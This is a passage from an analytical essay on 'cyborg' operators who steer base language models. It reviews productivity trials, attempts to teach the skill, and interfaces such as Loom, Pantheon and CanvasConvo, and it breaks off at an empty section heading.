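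There is some evidence on the other side. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) compared users with different levels of subject knowledge and AI literacy, and attributed the only significant difference to AI literacy. More AI-literate users seemed no better at getting information out of the model, but better at deciding what to do with it. However, the study tested 20 measures. If none of them really differed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 64% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% threshold.

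### Why expert developers got slower

A randomised trial can measure how much AI adds to what people could do without it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe a trial run by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 programmers with an average of five years' experience on the software they were working on. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each one.

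They took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards still believed they had been 20% faster. The models are now badly out of date, and so is the measured slowdown, but the trial is still useful for what it suggests about practice and knowledge of the subject.

Prior experience with AI tools made no visible difference. Just under half of the developers had used Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial, and AI slowed them down about as much as it slowed the rest. Leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI didn't change the result much, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with Cursor.

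The one apparent exception was a developer who was about 25% faster with AI and was thought to be the only one with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. After publication, a second developer corrected their self-reported experience to over 100 hours. AI had slowed this person down, and including their tasks changes the estimate for people with more than 50 hours from a 25% speedup to roughly zero. Two people are too few to show whether the skill simply takes longer to learn, and even a real speedup could mean that a heavy user had become worse at working without AI.

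Knowing the subject well seemed to reduce the benefit of AI. Developers using AI slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. They said the models lacked the undocumented knowledge that developers had built up over years, such as which odd lines of code had to stay because older data depended on them.

This doesn't contradict Anthropic's results, because Anthropic measured how well people did with AI, while Becker and colleagues measured how much AI changed people's speed. Suppose a novice needs ten hours for a task alone and six with AI, while an expert needs two hours alone and 2.4 with AI. With AI, the expert takes 20% longer and the novice takes 40% less time, but the expert is still two and a half times as fast. People who know the subject well can therefore be among the best at working with a model even when they are among those who gain least from it.

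METR tried to find out whether developers had since become faster. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers. The ten who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

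The intervals overlap too widely to credit the difference to the returning developers' extra practice. Many developers also refused to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR therefore thinks the real speedup was probably larger, but calls its data very weak evidence of the speedup's size.

The tools had also improved between the two trials, and a better model can make a large difference by itself. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people one of two Claude models and asked them to make a program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, got as far in about 4.4 hours as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight. A developer whose results improve over a year may have learned a lot or may just be using a better model.

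Asking users directly doesn't settle the question. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that those with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains. But developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their own speedup by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

### Does the skill carry over to a new model?

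None of these studies trained people on one model and tested them on another, so the evidence on whether skill carries over is indirect. The most useful evidence is from Anthropic's chat study, whose long-standing users had signed up by early August 2025. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 that November and Opus 4.6 around the week it sampled. The long-standing users' advantage remained after Anthropic adjusted for which model people were using, so it had apparently lasted through at least one new release. Their skill with Claude could have carried over, but they could also have relearned it quickly, or their advantage could always have come from knowing their subjects.

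Janus's experience points the other way, since the usual ways of steering GPT-3 had little effect on its tuned version, text-davinci-002. Janus could still describe the new model's behaviour accurately, so perhaps the habit of close observation carried over.

Some parts of an operator's skill seem more likely than others to carry over to a new model. A historian can spot a false claim about the French Revolution whichever model wrote it. Knowing that errors in a text make further errors more likely should help with any base model. But knowing that one model turns every dialogue into a quarrel after the third page may be useless with the next. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* describes AI literacy as a set of transferable abilities rather than familiarity with particular tools, but whether these abilities transfer between models needs to be tested separately.

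Such a test would randomly assign experienced users of model A and comparable beginners to work with either A or an unfamiliar model B. The share of the skill that carries over is the experienced group's lead on B divided by its lead on A. If experienced users score 70 and beginners 60 on A, and they score 66 and 62 on B, the leads are 10 and 4, so 40% of the skill has carried over. The two groups would have to know the subject equally well, or the historian's knowledge of France would look like skill with the model.

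### Who could become an operator?

Nearly every competent professional could learn to work this way if knowledge of the subject matters most, but far fewer could if success depends mainly on knowledge of the model, much of which they may have to relearn with each release. For chatbots and coding agents, the evidence weakly favours subject knowledge. Practice with the tools had no clear effect in METR's first trial, and the 4-point difference in Anthropic's chat data may not come from practice. The larger differences in Claude Code are associated with a factor that includes subject knowledge, perhaps among other things.

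For cyborg-style work with a base model, the two kinds of knowledge probably multiply each other. In the earlier formula for the quality of the continuation an operator picks, μ + r × m × σ, knowledge of the subject mainly raises the accuracy of judgement, r, while knowledge of the model mainly raises the average quality, μ, and the variety, σ. Suppose that the average is 5, the operator reads ten continuations (so m = 1.54), and a better opening raises σ from 2 to 3:

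| | Ordinary opening (σ = 2) | Better opening (σ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judge (r = 0.3) | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Good judge (r = 0.9) | 7.8 | 9.2 |

In this invented example, the better opening adds 0.5 for the poor judge and 1.4 for the good one. Someone who knows the model but not the subject would therefore lose much of the benefit of that knowledge. Someone who knows only the subject already does fairly well and has the most to gain from learning about the model.

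This suggests looking for operators among people who already know a subject, whether or not they have used AI much. How practical that is depends on how long they need to learn a model and how often they have to learn a new one. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about three months, or roughly 480 hours of full-time work, after Opus 4.5. If a new model takes 50 hours to learn, keeping up at that pace would take about a tenth of an operator's time. If it takes the 550 hours or so that janus may have spent on GPT-3, the next model would come out before the operator had finished learning the current one. An operator could avoid this by using the same base model for years, as long as somebody keeps it available.

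## Can the skill be taught?

There is no good evidence yet that teaching can produce skilled operators. Practitioners of cyborgism ran two training efforts in 2023 but reported no test of what participants had learned. Researchers have tested some shorter lessons, mostly about prompting tuned models. Those lessons cover the parts of the skill that are easiest to write down.

### The practitioners' own attempts

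Kees led a cyborgism team at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, with eleven participants and four outside collaborators. Remmelt (2023), in *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp edition 8*, lists six projects:

- Scaffold, an app that simulated a research forum, showed users what comments their draft posts might attract.
- Cyberduck, a plugin for a note-taking program, asked users questions to stimulate their thinking and looked up relevant alignment research.
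- One participant developed a search method for guiding GPT's text towards a chosen objective.
- Another blended the outputs of different models, to give a large model the benefits of tuning a small one.
- A third wrote with heavy help from GPT and produced the posts *The Compleat Cybornaut* and *The Philosophical Cyborg*.
- A group called the Cyborg Training team wrote a contest entry on collective identity.

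The whole team used Loom with the base model code-davinci-002, and an experienced prompt engineer advised them throughout. According to the summary, they learned to steer base models, a skill very different from using chat models. But GPT-4 wrote most of the summary, which contains no test results. Kees also fell ill at the start of the camp, so a disappointing result would not have shown that teaching fails.

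Eleven people would have been enough for a crude test. At the start of the course, each could have predicted how a model would continue fifty openings, then done the same with fifty new ones at the end. With so few people, the test would have reliably detected only a large average improvement, roughly equal to the standard deviation of the individual changes. But a course that gave people deep intuitions about a model should produce a large improvement.

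The team's other products could have served as teaching material. Cyberduck came from a group called the Prompt Libraries team, whose name suggests a plan to collect good openings for others to reuse, but the summary mentions only the plugin. The two posts now appear with the original essay in the *Cyborgism* sequence on the Alignment Forum. If a written introduction or a library of openings worked, it could spread the skill with very little effort. Either would be easy to test by giving it to half of a group of beginners and comparing their results with the other half's.

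Janus and Kees became mentors that summer at MATS, a training programme for new AI safety researchers, where cyborgism was one of twelve research areas. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) describes four weeks of remote training followed by eight weeks of research, mostly in Berkeley. Twelve weeks of full-time work is about 480 hours, close to the roughly 550 hours that janus may have spent with GPT-3. The programme also held a workshop on exploring base models with Loom.

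MATS surveyed its scholars in detail but didn't ask them about steering models. On average, they rated the improvement in their technical skills at 7.2 out of 10, compared with what they would otherwise have learned that summer. Mentors rated the scholars' technical skills at 7.0, where 5 meant average for a researcher in the field. These averages cover the whole programme, and most of its 60 scholars worked on other subjects. Rocket and colleagues don't give results by research area, so we can't tell from these figures whether the cyborgism scholars got better at steering models.

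We could have learned little about ordinary users even from a measured gain. MATS accepted only 69 of 461 applicants into the training phase, and 60 continued to the research phase. These were talented people who wanted to spend a summer on AI safety, and they may learn to use a base model much faster than most office workers.

The programme's experience also suggests that apprenticeship could spread the skill only slowly at first. Most scholars (61%) said that at least half the value of MATS came from their mentor, but mentors often had only an hour or two a week for technical discussion. Rocket and colleagues describe mentor time as their main constraint. Two mentors would train eight people each summer at the programme's average of four scholars per mentor. If half of all graduates became mentors themselves, the number of mentors would triple every year, and they would train 648 people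 in the fifth summer, compared with eight if no graduates taught.

There is little public sign of such growth. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* names janus and Kees under this approach and gives the number of full-time staff as a question mark. It lists one output for the year, an interface called Pantheon. The 2025 edition, by Arb Research, has no section on cyborgism among the active research areas it describes. Arb warns that an omission is not strong evidence, and its reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. They focused on papers and blog posts and left out Discord servers, so they could easily have missed people who learned from the cyborgism community on Discord.

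### What short lessons change

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a 2023 trial at Boston Consulting Group that also tested whether a brief lesson in prompting helped. Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents about prompting. Some consultants developed ideas for a new product, a task GPT-4 did well. The others had to pick the right brand to invest in, and GPT-4 tended to mislead them.

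| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of product work, compared with no AI | – | 38% higher | 42.5% higher |
| Chose the right brand | 84% | 70% | 60% |

Nearly all of the improvement in the product work came from access to GPT-4, and little came from the lesson. On the brand question, people who took the lesson answered correctly 10 percentage points less often than people who were only given GPT-4. With groups of this size, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 12 points, so the lesson may have done no harm, but it is unlikely to have raised the share of right answers by more than about two points.

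The lesson may have failed on the brand question because it taught the consultants to get better answers from GPT-4 (framing) but not to recognise bad ones (judging). People who have just learned to get impressive answers may also become more inclined to believe them, though the trial can't show that this happened. A current model might well solve the brand case, so the percentages are out of date. The trial is still a reason to test training on tasks where the model fails as well as on those where it succeeds.

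Later work has tried more individual teaching. *Prompt Coach* (2026) describes an AI tutor that teaches professional software developers to write prompts for code. Before tutoring, their prompts averaged 63 points on a scale combining eight aspects of quality, a moderate score by the paper's standards. Prompts improved after fairly brief tutoring, and nobody's became meaningfully worse. All participants agreed that the tutor had improved their skills.

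A language model scored the prompts using the same instructions the tutor used to evaluate them during the lessons. The developers may have learned to write better prompts in general, or only prompts that this evaluator scores highly. The evidence would be more convincing if their prompts produced better code on new tasks, with a model the tutor had not used. Their unanimous agreement adds little, given that METR's developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

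*Prompt Coach* also found that years of programming experience hardly predicted how good the developers' prompts were before tutoring. The correlation was 0.11, so experience accounted for about 1% of the variation. *Prompt Coach* presents this as a sign that writing prompts is a separate skill. That may be right, but years of experience are a crude measure of knowledge, and a clear, complete prompt can still describe the wrong program.

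### Learning the subject with AI's help

Future operators will need to know their subjects, and they may well learn them with AI available. Shen and Tamkin studied this kind of learning in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that they had professional software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, with or without AI, and then take a quiz on it. Engineers who had used AI scored 17% lower. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, so the typical engineer in the AI group did worse than about 77% of those who had learned without it. The AI group also didn't finish significantly faster.

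The engineers who stayed engaged with the work while using AI tended to keep their learning, and most of the losses were among those who delegated. Shen and Tamkin found this by reviewing screen recordings after the experiment. They had not told anyone which way to work, so the engaged engineers may have been more curious or started with more relevant knowledge.

Other trials disagree about whether AI helps or harms learning on average. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes three more:

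- Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested 211 people under supervision. Access to an assistant raised their later scores without it by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain was still there a week later.
- In a group of trials with 1,222 participants, AI improved people's work while they had it but lowered their later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations.
- Fan and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT improved the essays of 117 participants but made no detectable difference to what they learned or could apply elsewhere. People using it also monitored their own work less.

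The trials' results are more consistent about which people learn. Contractor and Reyes found lasting gains mainly among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text lost their gains once they no longer had access. In the larger group of trials, the harm was mostly to participants who asked for solutions instead of hints. These comparisons have the same weakness as Shen and Tamkin's, because the researchers decided who got AI but not how people used it. A better trial would randomly assign some learners an assistant that only explains and others one that provides solutions.

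It is hard to predict from these results how cyborg-style work would affect a learner. An operator constantly reads, compares and rejects continuations, which looks like engagement. But the model writes nearly all of the text, and a beginner who can't spot the false continuation among ten may learn from it.

If learning a subject by leaning on the model makes people worse judges, it could cancel out what they gain from knowing the model. Suppose a course teaches trainees to write openings that raise the variety of a model's continuations, σ, from 2 to 3, but their reliance on the model leaves their judgement, r, at 0.6 when it could have been 0.9. In the earlier formula for the quality an operator can expect, μ + r × m × σ, the product of r and σ is 1.8 either way, so the better openings only make up for the weaker judgement. This is another reason to recruit people who already know a subject,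 or to have trainees attempt each problem themselves before they generate anything.

### Rules and judgement

A teacher could explain part of what operators know in an afternoon, including that a base model continues a document instead of answering a question, that a clichéd opening makes its continuations more alike, and that early branches deserve more reading than late ones. Some checks are also easy to teach. The consultants who asked GPT-4 to defend its own calculation could have learned in a minute to do the calculation separately. Getting people to keep following such a rule when they are busy may take longer than teaching it.

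The deep intuition that Kees and janus wanted is harder to write down. A beginner may know that the opening determines what follows but be unable to tell which of two openings will turn into a quarrel. People probably learn this by making many attempts and seeing the results, so they should learn faster when they find out sooner whether they were right.

Someone learning to predict a model can check their predictions almost immediately. A trainee could read an opening, estimate how many of twenty continuations will turn into dialogue, then generate them and count. Ordinary work on Loom offers similar practice, because the trainee can make a prediction before every choice. If they read five continuations per choice and spend 20 seconds on each continuation, they will make about 36 choices an hour, or 1,800 in fifty hours.

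However, each result is noisy. If half of all possible continuations turn into dialogue, a batch of twenty will usually contain between six and fourteen that do. A trainee who correctly guessed ten could easily see six and conclude that the guess was wrong. Keeping a running score over a hundred predictions would be better than changing one's mind after each batch.

Feedback on judgement is much slower than feedback on predicting the model. A researcher may wait months to find out whether an idea was any good, and may never find out about the ideas they discarded. Until then, they have only their own opinion of the text, which is weak evidence because people with poor judgement also like what they choose. Someone could therefore spend 500 hours on Loom and become excellent at predicting a model while hardly improving at choosing between its ideas.

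Teachers could speed up learning with exercises whose answers are already known. They could plant errors in some of the continuations of a proof, use forecasting questions whose outcomes the trainee doesn't know, or have several specialists rank ten objections to an argument before the trainee picks one. Each exercise would teach judgement about one subject, so a trainee who learned to spot bad proofs might be no better at spotting bad history.

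Framing falls between predicting and judging, because trainees can see at once what kind of text their opening produces but need judgement to tell whether it is useful. Perspective-taking may be another skill to teach, though Riedl and Weidmann observed it without trying to train it.

### A trial that could settle the question

To find out whether teaching works, researchers would have to give many hours of training to people who had not sought it out. They could recruit professionals who know a subject but have never used a base model, and randomly assign them to three groups:

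- Coached operators would spend fifty hours on Loom with an experienced operator's help, scored predictions and exercises in judgement.
- Uncoached operators would spend fifty hours on Loom after a short introduction to the controls.
- Chatbot users would spend fifty hours working on the same subject with an ordinary chatbot.

Comparing the two Loom groups would show what coaching adds to practice, and comparing the uncoached Loom group with the chatbot users would show whether practice on Loom helps more than the same time spent with the more familiar chatbot.

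Every group in a trial should get something useful to do, because people often improve when they receive attention and practise for a test. *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (2026) describes a small trial that did this. It randomly assigned 55 people to a 45-minute lesson on prompting a model for code or to a lesson on understanding code. The two groups' average scores on a preliminary test were almost equal, at 3.71 and 3.63.

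A trial of that size can reliably detect only a large effect. Comparing 28 people with 27 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, or a somewhat smaller one if the analysis adjusts for people's earlier scores. To detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, researchers would need about 100 people in each group. Three groups of that size would practise for 15,000 hours in total, which would cost $450,000 at $30 an hour, not counting coaches' pay. If everyone practised for as long as janus, the cost would be nearly $5 million.

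Fifty hours may be too few to make someone an expert, but they should show whether people are on the way. Researchers could test everyone after 5, 20 and 50 hours. If most of the improvement came in the first five, a short course would be enough. If people were still improving steadily at fifty, it would be worth paying for a smaller group to continue.

The tests should use tasks that no participant has practised, and some should use a base model that no participant has tried. For the final task, participants might have two hours to produce the best objections they can to an argument in their field. Specialists would rate these objections, mixed with others from people working alone and from an agent working alone, without knowing who had written each one or how. The comparison with the agent is needed because a course could make people much better at using Loom and still leave them worse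 off than if they had handed the task to an agent.

Dropouts could distort the comparison. If the weakest fifth of the Loom users gave up, the average ability of those who remained would be about 0.35 standard deviations higher, even if nobody had learned anything. This is almost as large as the effect the trial is designed to detect. Researchers would have to test the people who quit too, and count them in the group they were assigned to. Another test six months later, without practice in between, would show whether the skill lasts.

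If both Loom groups improved by the same amount, the skill could spread wherever people had the tools and the time. If only the coached group improved, its spread would depend on finding enough coaches, which was already difficult at MATS. If a few people improved enormously and the rest hardly at all, a few hours on Loom might be more useful as a way to find talented people than as the start of a course for everyone.

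## Can an interface supply what the user lacks?

Software now does much of the work in cyborg-style writing, such as generating continuations and keeping track of branches. There is much less evidence that it can supply an operator's skill. Of the five abilities an operator seems to need, framing has been tested most directly, and in that trial automatic help made people's results worse. Software that supports judging can make people more cautious, but it hasn't clearly improved their choices. The evidence on predicting, timing and noticing drift is mostly users' impressions.

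### Loom's successors

At first, it was hard even to get a good version of Loom. One reader who tried it after the 2023 essay came out found it fun but sometimes frustrating, and asked for a video of someone like janus using it. Janus replied that the open version was old and difficult to use, that the newer versions were proprietary or not public, and that anyone interested could send a private message. Another reader couldn't find Bonsai, a version of Loom shown in the essay and hosted by the AI safety company Conjecture.

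The *Loom plugin for Obsidian* made Loom easier to obtain by rebuilding it inside Obsidian, a note-taking program. It is also meant to be easier to use than the original. The user presses two keys at any point in a note to generate several continuations, and a sidebar shows the tree of continuations and the settings. People who already keep notes in Obsidian don't have to learn a new program or copy text back and forth.

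Users still have to connect the plugin to a model provider and know that a base model will continue their notes instead of answering them. Ecosyste.ms' *loom(sidian)* reproduces the plugin's instructions, which begin with a line in capitals urging users to read them. Someone who has read them can generate ten continuations in a few seconds, but still has to write the opening and pick a continuation.

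Pantheon, which came out of the cyborgism project in 2024, is meant to spare the user most of this. *Pantheon Interface* describes Loom as "LLM-centered", because the person has to adapt to the model, and Pantheon as "human-centered". The user types a stream of short thoughts, as if in a diary, and AI characters comment on them or ask questions. Because the characters respond unprompted, the user doesn't have to write an opening for a model or decide when to call on it. A user who reaches a dead end can still use branching.

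Pantheon's developers wanted base models to play these characters. They wrote openings that gave the characters interesting personalities, but the output turned to nonsense when the models had to respond to a user's own text, which looked nothing like those openings. The developers switched to a tuned model for the comments and kept a base model only to predict the user's next thought. They suggest software could one day rewrite the user's text to fit a base model's story, or use a base model to feed ideas to a tuned one. Until something like this works, an interface that lets people write naturally may have to give up much of the variety that makes base models attractive to operators.

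Pantheon also had more ordinary problems. Users needed an OpenAI account with payment details, and at least $5 of past spending to use the default model. One person entered a key and got only error messages. Another lost their work by opening the program in two browser tabs. A company could fix all of this fairly easily, so Pantheon's small audience is weak evidence about whether people want such a tool.

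### Branching in the hands of other users

The closest thing to a test of Loom on beginners is *generAItor* (Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues, 2024), which used a different branching tool and a very old base model, GPT-2. Six people with no background in computational linguistics wrote with the tool, which displayed the most likely next tokens as a tree, with their probabilities, and let users follow a different branch or edit the text. Each person worked for 15 to 25 minutes alongside a researcher.

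All six found the tool easy to use. They said the alternative paths helped them come up with ideas, and the tree made it easy to spot and discard repetitive text. But they disliked how much they had to do by hand, and some wanted the tool to offer whole sentences instead of tokens. One felt the model was working against him while he tried to steer it. Spinner and colleagues didn't compare the results with text people wrote in other ways, so the study shows that beginners can operate a tree, but not that it helps them write better.

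Four linguists tried the tool on a different task, investigating how models behave. They learned the controls in a minute or two, but only two explored with much enthusiasm, and the other two needed more guidance. Knowing how to use a branching tool evidently doesn't give people ideas about what to try with it.

One of the linguists also noticed that the tree could mislead. If hundreds of tokens are about equally likely, a display of the top few makes it look as though the model has only a few options. An operator needs to know how much a model's continuations will vary, and this display hides that variety where it is greatest. Showing the combined probability of the omitted tokens would help.

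In *Conversations in Space*, Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026) studied branching in everyday work by giving 24 people, mostly experienced chatbot users, a program called CanvasConvo for five days. It looked like an ordinary chat with a tuned model, but users could branch from any message and see the whole conversation as a map. Before building it, the researchers interviewed eight heavy users, seven of whom complained that exploring an alternative meant starting again or cluttering the conversation. One described copying everything into a new chat as a "five-minute tax".

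Users liked CanvasConvo, giving it 78.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, where 68 is the usual benchmark, and 96% said it was easy to revisit earlier parts of a conversation. But they didn't branch much. They created 79 branches in 1,225 messages, or one for every 15 or 16, and never went more than two levels deep, while Janus branches at least once a paragraph. Even the 79 branches may overstate users' interest, because a required guided task encouraged everyone to make several.

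One participant never used the map and kept scrolling out of habit. Others preferred an ordinary chat for quick questions. Some were unsure what a new branch contained. One said, "I didn't know what the branch knows and what it doesn't know."

This confusion matters a lot when users try to predict what a model will do. In Loom, a branch includes everything above it in the tree and nothing from the branches beside it. Someone who doesn't realise this may expect the model to take account of a decision they made in another branch, and be puzzled when it doesn't. Amin and colleagues suggest displaying what each branch has inherited. That would show users what text the model receives, but not how it is likely to respond.

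CanvasConvo also had no way to merge two branches, which some users wanted. Merging is difficult because branches can conflict. If a character dies in one branch and marries in the other, someone has to decide which happened, and automatic merging would leave that choice about the story to the software.

Branching can reduce drift even if the user never notices any. Rejected ideas can keep influencing a model's answers while they stay in its context. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) compared conversations that kept side explorations in separate branches with conversations that kept everything in one thread, across 30 programming scenarios. The branched versions scored 4.6% higher for focus and 6.8% higher for awareness of context. Twenty scenarios improved, nine didn't change and one got slightly worse. The largest improvements, of one point out of ten, came when someone had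 explored two conflicting designs and the model had begun to mix them up.

These gains are modest, and the test favoured branching. The single-thread conversations averaged 31 messages, 18 of which were added to pollute the context. Real conversations may contain less clutter, and real users may forget to branch before they explore. Branching also doesn't stop the model from gradually drifting away from the premise within a branch, so someone still has to notice when that happens.

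### Help with the opening

People without AI expertise have struggled to write good openings since chatbots became popular. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) studied how these users design prompts. According to Amin and colleagues' summary, they tried things opportunistically, had trouble saying exactly what they wanted, and lacked a systematic way to evaluate the results. Models have improved enormously since then, but *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of research on prompting, still describes it as a skilled process that can challenge experienced users.

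Giving people written advice is the simplest remedy, but many ignore it. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) describes 16 people who asked a chatbot for help with software. Some thought it worked like a search engine. Participants said the prompting guidelines were unnecessary because trying their own prompts was faster. Only two broke the task into steps, as such guidelines usually recommend, and got the output they wanted. Many users probably also ignore the plugin's request to read its instructions.

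Saved prompts didn't catch on in CanvasConvo either. Five of the 24 participants created templates, and the whole group used templates only 18 times in five days.

Software can avoid this problem by rewriting people's prompts for them. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) tested this with image models in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, and planned their analysis in advance. They randomly assigned 1,893 people to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting every prompt first. Each person saw a picture and had at least ten attempts to reproduce it by describing it to the model. A separate program measured how closely the images resembled the target.

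People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the target image than people using DALL-E 2. To find out why, Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, which produced 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts, through trial and error, once they saw what the new model could do. People at all skill levels benefited.

Having GPT-4 automatically rewrite people's prompts eliminated 58% of the improvement, leaving 42%. Old prompts written for a worse model achieved 51% of it. The two results may be too close to distinguish, but the rewriting clearly didn't replace what people learned by themselves.

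GPT-4 typically added detail or restructured the description. If the target is a photograph of a bare grey wall and the rewriter adds a painting, the user gets a worse match and can't see why. Hidden rewriting also makes it harder to learn how the model behaves, because a user who changes one word doesn't know what else has changed.

The experiment took place in December 2023, and a current model would probably rewrite prompts better. Copying a fixed picture is also an unusually strict task, and someone who only wants an attractive poster may welcome the extra detail. However, an operator steering a text often has a precise intention, and adding plausible detail serves it poorly. Software that showed its suggested prompt and let the user reject parts of it might do better, but Jahani and colleagues didn't test that.

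### Variety without a base model

Software can more safely help users get varied answers, because it can let them choose among the results. The usual setting for this is temperature, which works poorly on tuned models. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) investigates why temperature and similar settings often fail to recover meaningful variety, and warns that variety is misleading if many of the answers are bad.

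Zhang and colleagues proposed another method, Verbalized Sampling, in 2025. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the software asks a tuned model for several different answers, each with a probability, instead of just one. It then picks one at random according to those probabilities. For example, a model asked for the opening of a story might nearly always begin with a storm. Asked for five openings with probabilities, it might offer the storm at 40%, a funeral at 25%, a missed train at 15%, a wrong number at 12% and a talking dog at 8%. The software would then choose an opening other than the storm 60% of the time.

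The model writes these probabilities as text, and they may not match how often it would actually begin with a funeral. An operator can ignore them and read all five openings. Because the model writes the openings in one list, it can avoid repeating itself, which it can't do when the software generates five answers separately.

Verbalized Sampling asks a model for several answers and their probabilities. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) calls it a state-of-the-art way to get variety by prompting, but asking for the probabilities may add nothing. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with simply asking a model for all the answers it could think of, using questions with many possible answers. The paper measured coverage, which rises as a model lists more of those answers. When the models gave up to ten answers, a small Llama model's coverage was 48% with either prompt, and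 GPT-4o's was 46.6% with probabilities and 48.2% without. At a hundred answers, Llama's coverage was slightly higher with probabilities (93.8% against 92.4%) and GPT-4o's was lower (87.2% against 92.8%).

So most of the benefit seems to come from asking for a list. Ordinary users could get this benefit without a base model or special training, since any chat program could add the request automatically and show the results side by side. This would raise σ, the variety in the earlier formula for the quality an operator can expect. But covering known answers doesn't guarantee good ideas, and nobody in these comparisons had to build a long text by choosing from one list after another.

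Developers could also restore some of the variety by changing the model itself, and users would not need to know about the change. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* replaces some layers of a tuned model with the corresponding layers of the original base model. In its tests on open-ended questions, the modified models gave more varied answers than unmodified tuned models, and the answers remained mostly correct. The modified models' answers were still more varied when both used Verbalized Sampling.

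### Help with judging

Interfaces can also help people recognise the best continuation by putting several side by side or by showing the evidence for what a model wrote.

*LLMartini* (2025) describes a program that sends one request to several models, highlights the differences between their answers and merges them. Users said it made comparing the answers much less of a burden. People with less experience of language models particularly liked the merging because it was quick and convenient. However, merging long answers could lose details, and a beginner who reads only the merged version won't know what is missing.

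Some users picked the models whose styles differed most, just to learn how each behaved, which is closer to what janus did. Comparing models side by side could be a good way to practise predicting them, but *LLMartini* treats this kind of exploration as an unexpected use and doesn't report whether anyone's predictions improved.

*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in a model's answer about scientific papers to its evidence. Participants used both this interface and a simpler one for writing tasks. They trusted the model less when they could see the evidence, but they didn't edit much more heavily. *PaperTrail* suggests that learning the interface took attention away from the writing, and that the interface may have seemed so transparent that people relied on it anyway.

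People may also check less when nobody is watching. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports two studies of how people use the sources and explanations that accompany a model's answers. People clicked on sources at an average rate of 63.8% when thinking aloud in front of a researcher, but 25.8% in an online experiment. The tasks and answers differed too, so observation may not explain the whole gap. Still, a feature that works in a laboratory can fail at home because people don't use it.

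Links to evidence also help with some kinds of judgement more than others. They can help an operator catch a false claim about a published paper, but the operator can't click on a source to find out which of ten objections to a new argument is the most original.

### A model that withholds answers

Ming tried making people think by giving them a model that refused to answer. Ming tuned a weak open model to prompt people's reasoning without telling them what to predict, and gave it to 30 people in ten teams, separate from the main forecasting study. Lower Brier scores are better:

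| | Ordinary models | Model that withheld answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 42 | 30 |
| Share who were cyborgs | 21% | 30% |
| Cyborgs' Brier score | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Automators' Brier score | 10.4 | 14.9 |
| Satisfaction out of 10 | not reported | about 1–2 |

The automators in the second group are people who Ming thinks would have copied an answer if they could have. They did about as badly as people working without AI, who scored 14.7.

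The cyborgs' score is surprisingly good for people whose model gave them no answers. If it holds up, it suggests that a model can be useful mainly as a source of questions, which is also the idea behind Pantheon. But the difference between 21% and 30% is only about three people, the size of one team. At the original rate, about six of the 30 people would have been cyborgs, and there were nine. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 12 percentage points lower to 29 points higher, even if we ignore teammates' influence on each other.

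Ming also didn't randomly assign people to the two groups, and classified their styles afterwards. Everyone has to have some sort of conversation with a model that won't answer, so a person might have looked more like a cyborg without becoming one. Nobody checked whether participants forecast better later with an ordinary model, so we don't know whether they learned anything.

If we take the figures at face value, the design would probably have made the average forecast worse. Automators were 57% of the main group. If all the extra cyborgs would otherwise have been automators, the design converted about 15% of the automators. Each convert would improve by 6.2 points and each remaining automator would get worse by 4.5, so the average score across both would be about 2.9 points worse. The design would have to convert about 42% to break even. The result would be better if the converts would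 otherwise have been validators, who scored 31.7, but even then the converts' gains would only roughly cancel the automators' losses.

Users would also have little reason to choose this model, because the effort is immediate and the benefit comes later or goes unnoticed. Ming's participants rated the model right after the session, before they could find out whether their forecasts were correct. Their ratings were uniformly poor, so apparently even the people who forecast well didn't enjoy using it. Outside a study, they could have switched to an ordinary chatbot.

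Some of the dissatisfaction may have been with the quality of the model, because Ming had started with the weakest one available. A strong model that asked good questions might be more popular. An interface could also ask users for their own attempt before answering normally. In ChatBench, people who had to try each question before talking to Llama scored slightly higher than those who went straight to the chat, and the model still gave them answers. Schools and employers could require a more demanding design, since they care about what people learn and don't depend on users choosing it.

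### Who steers when the software chooses?

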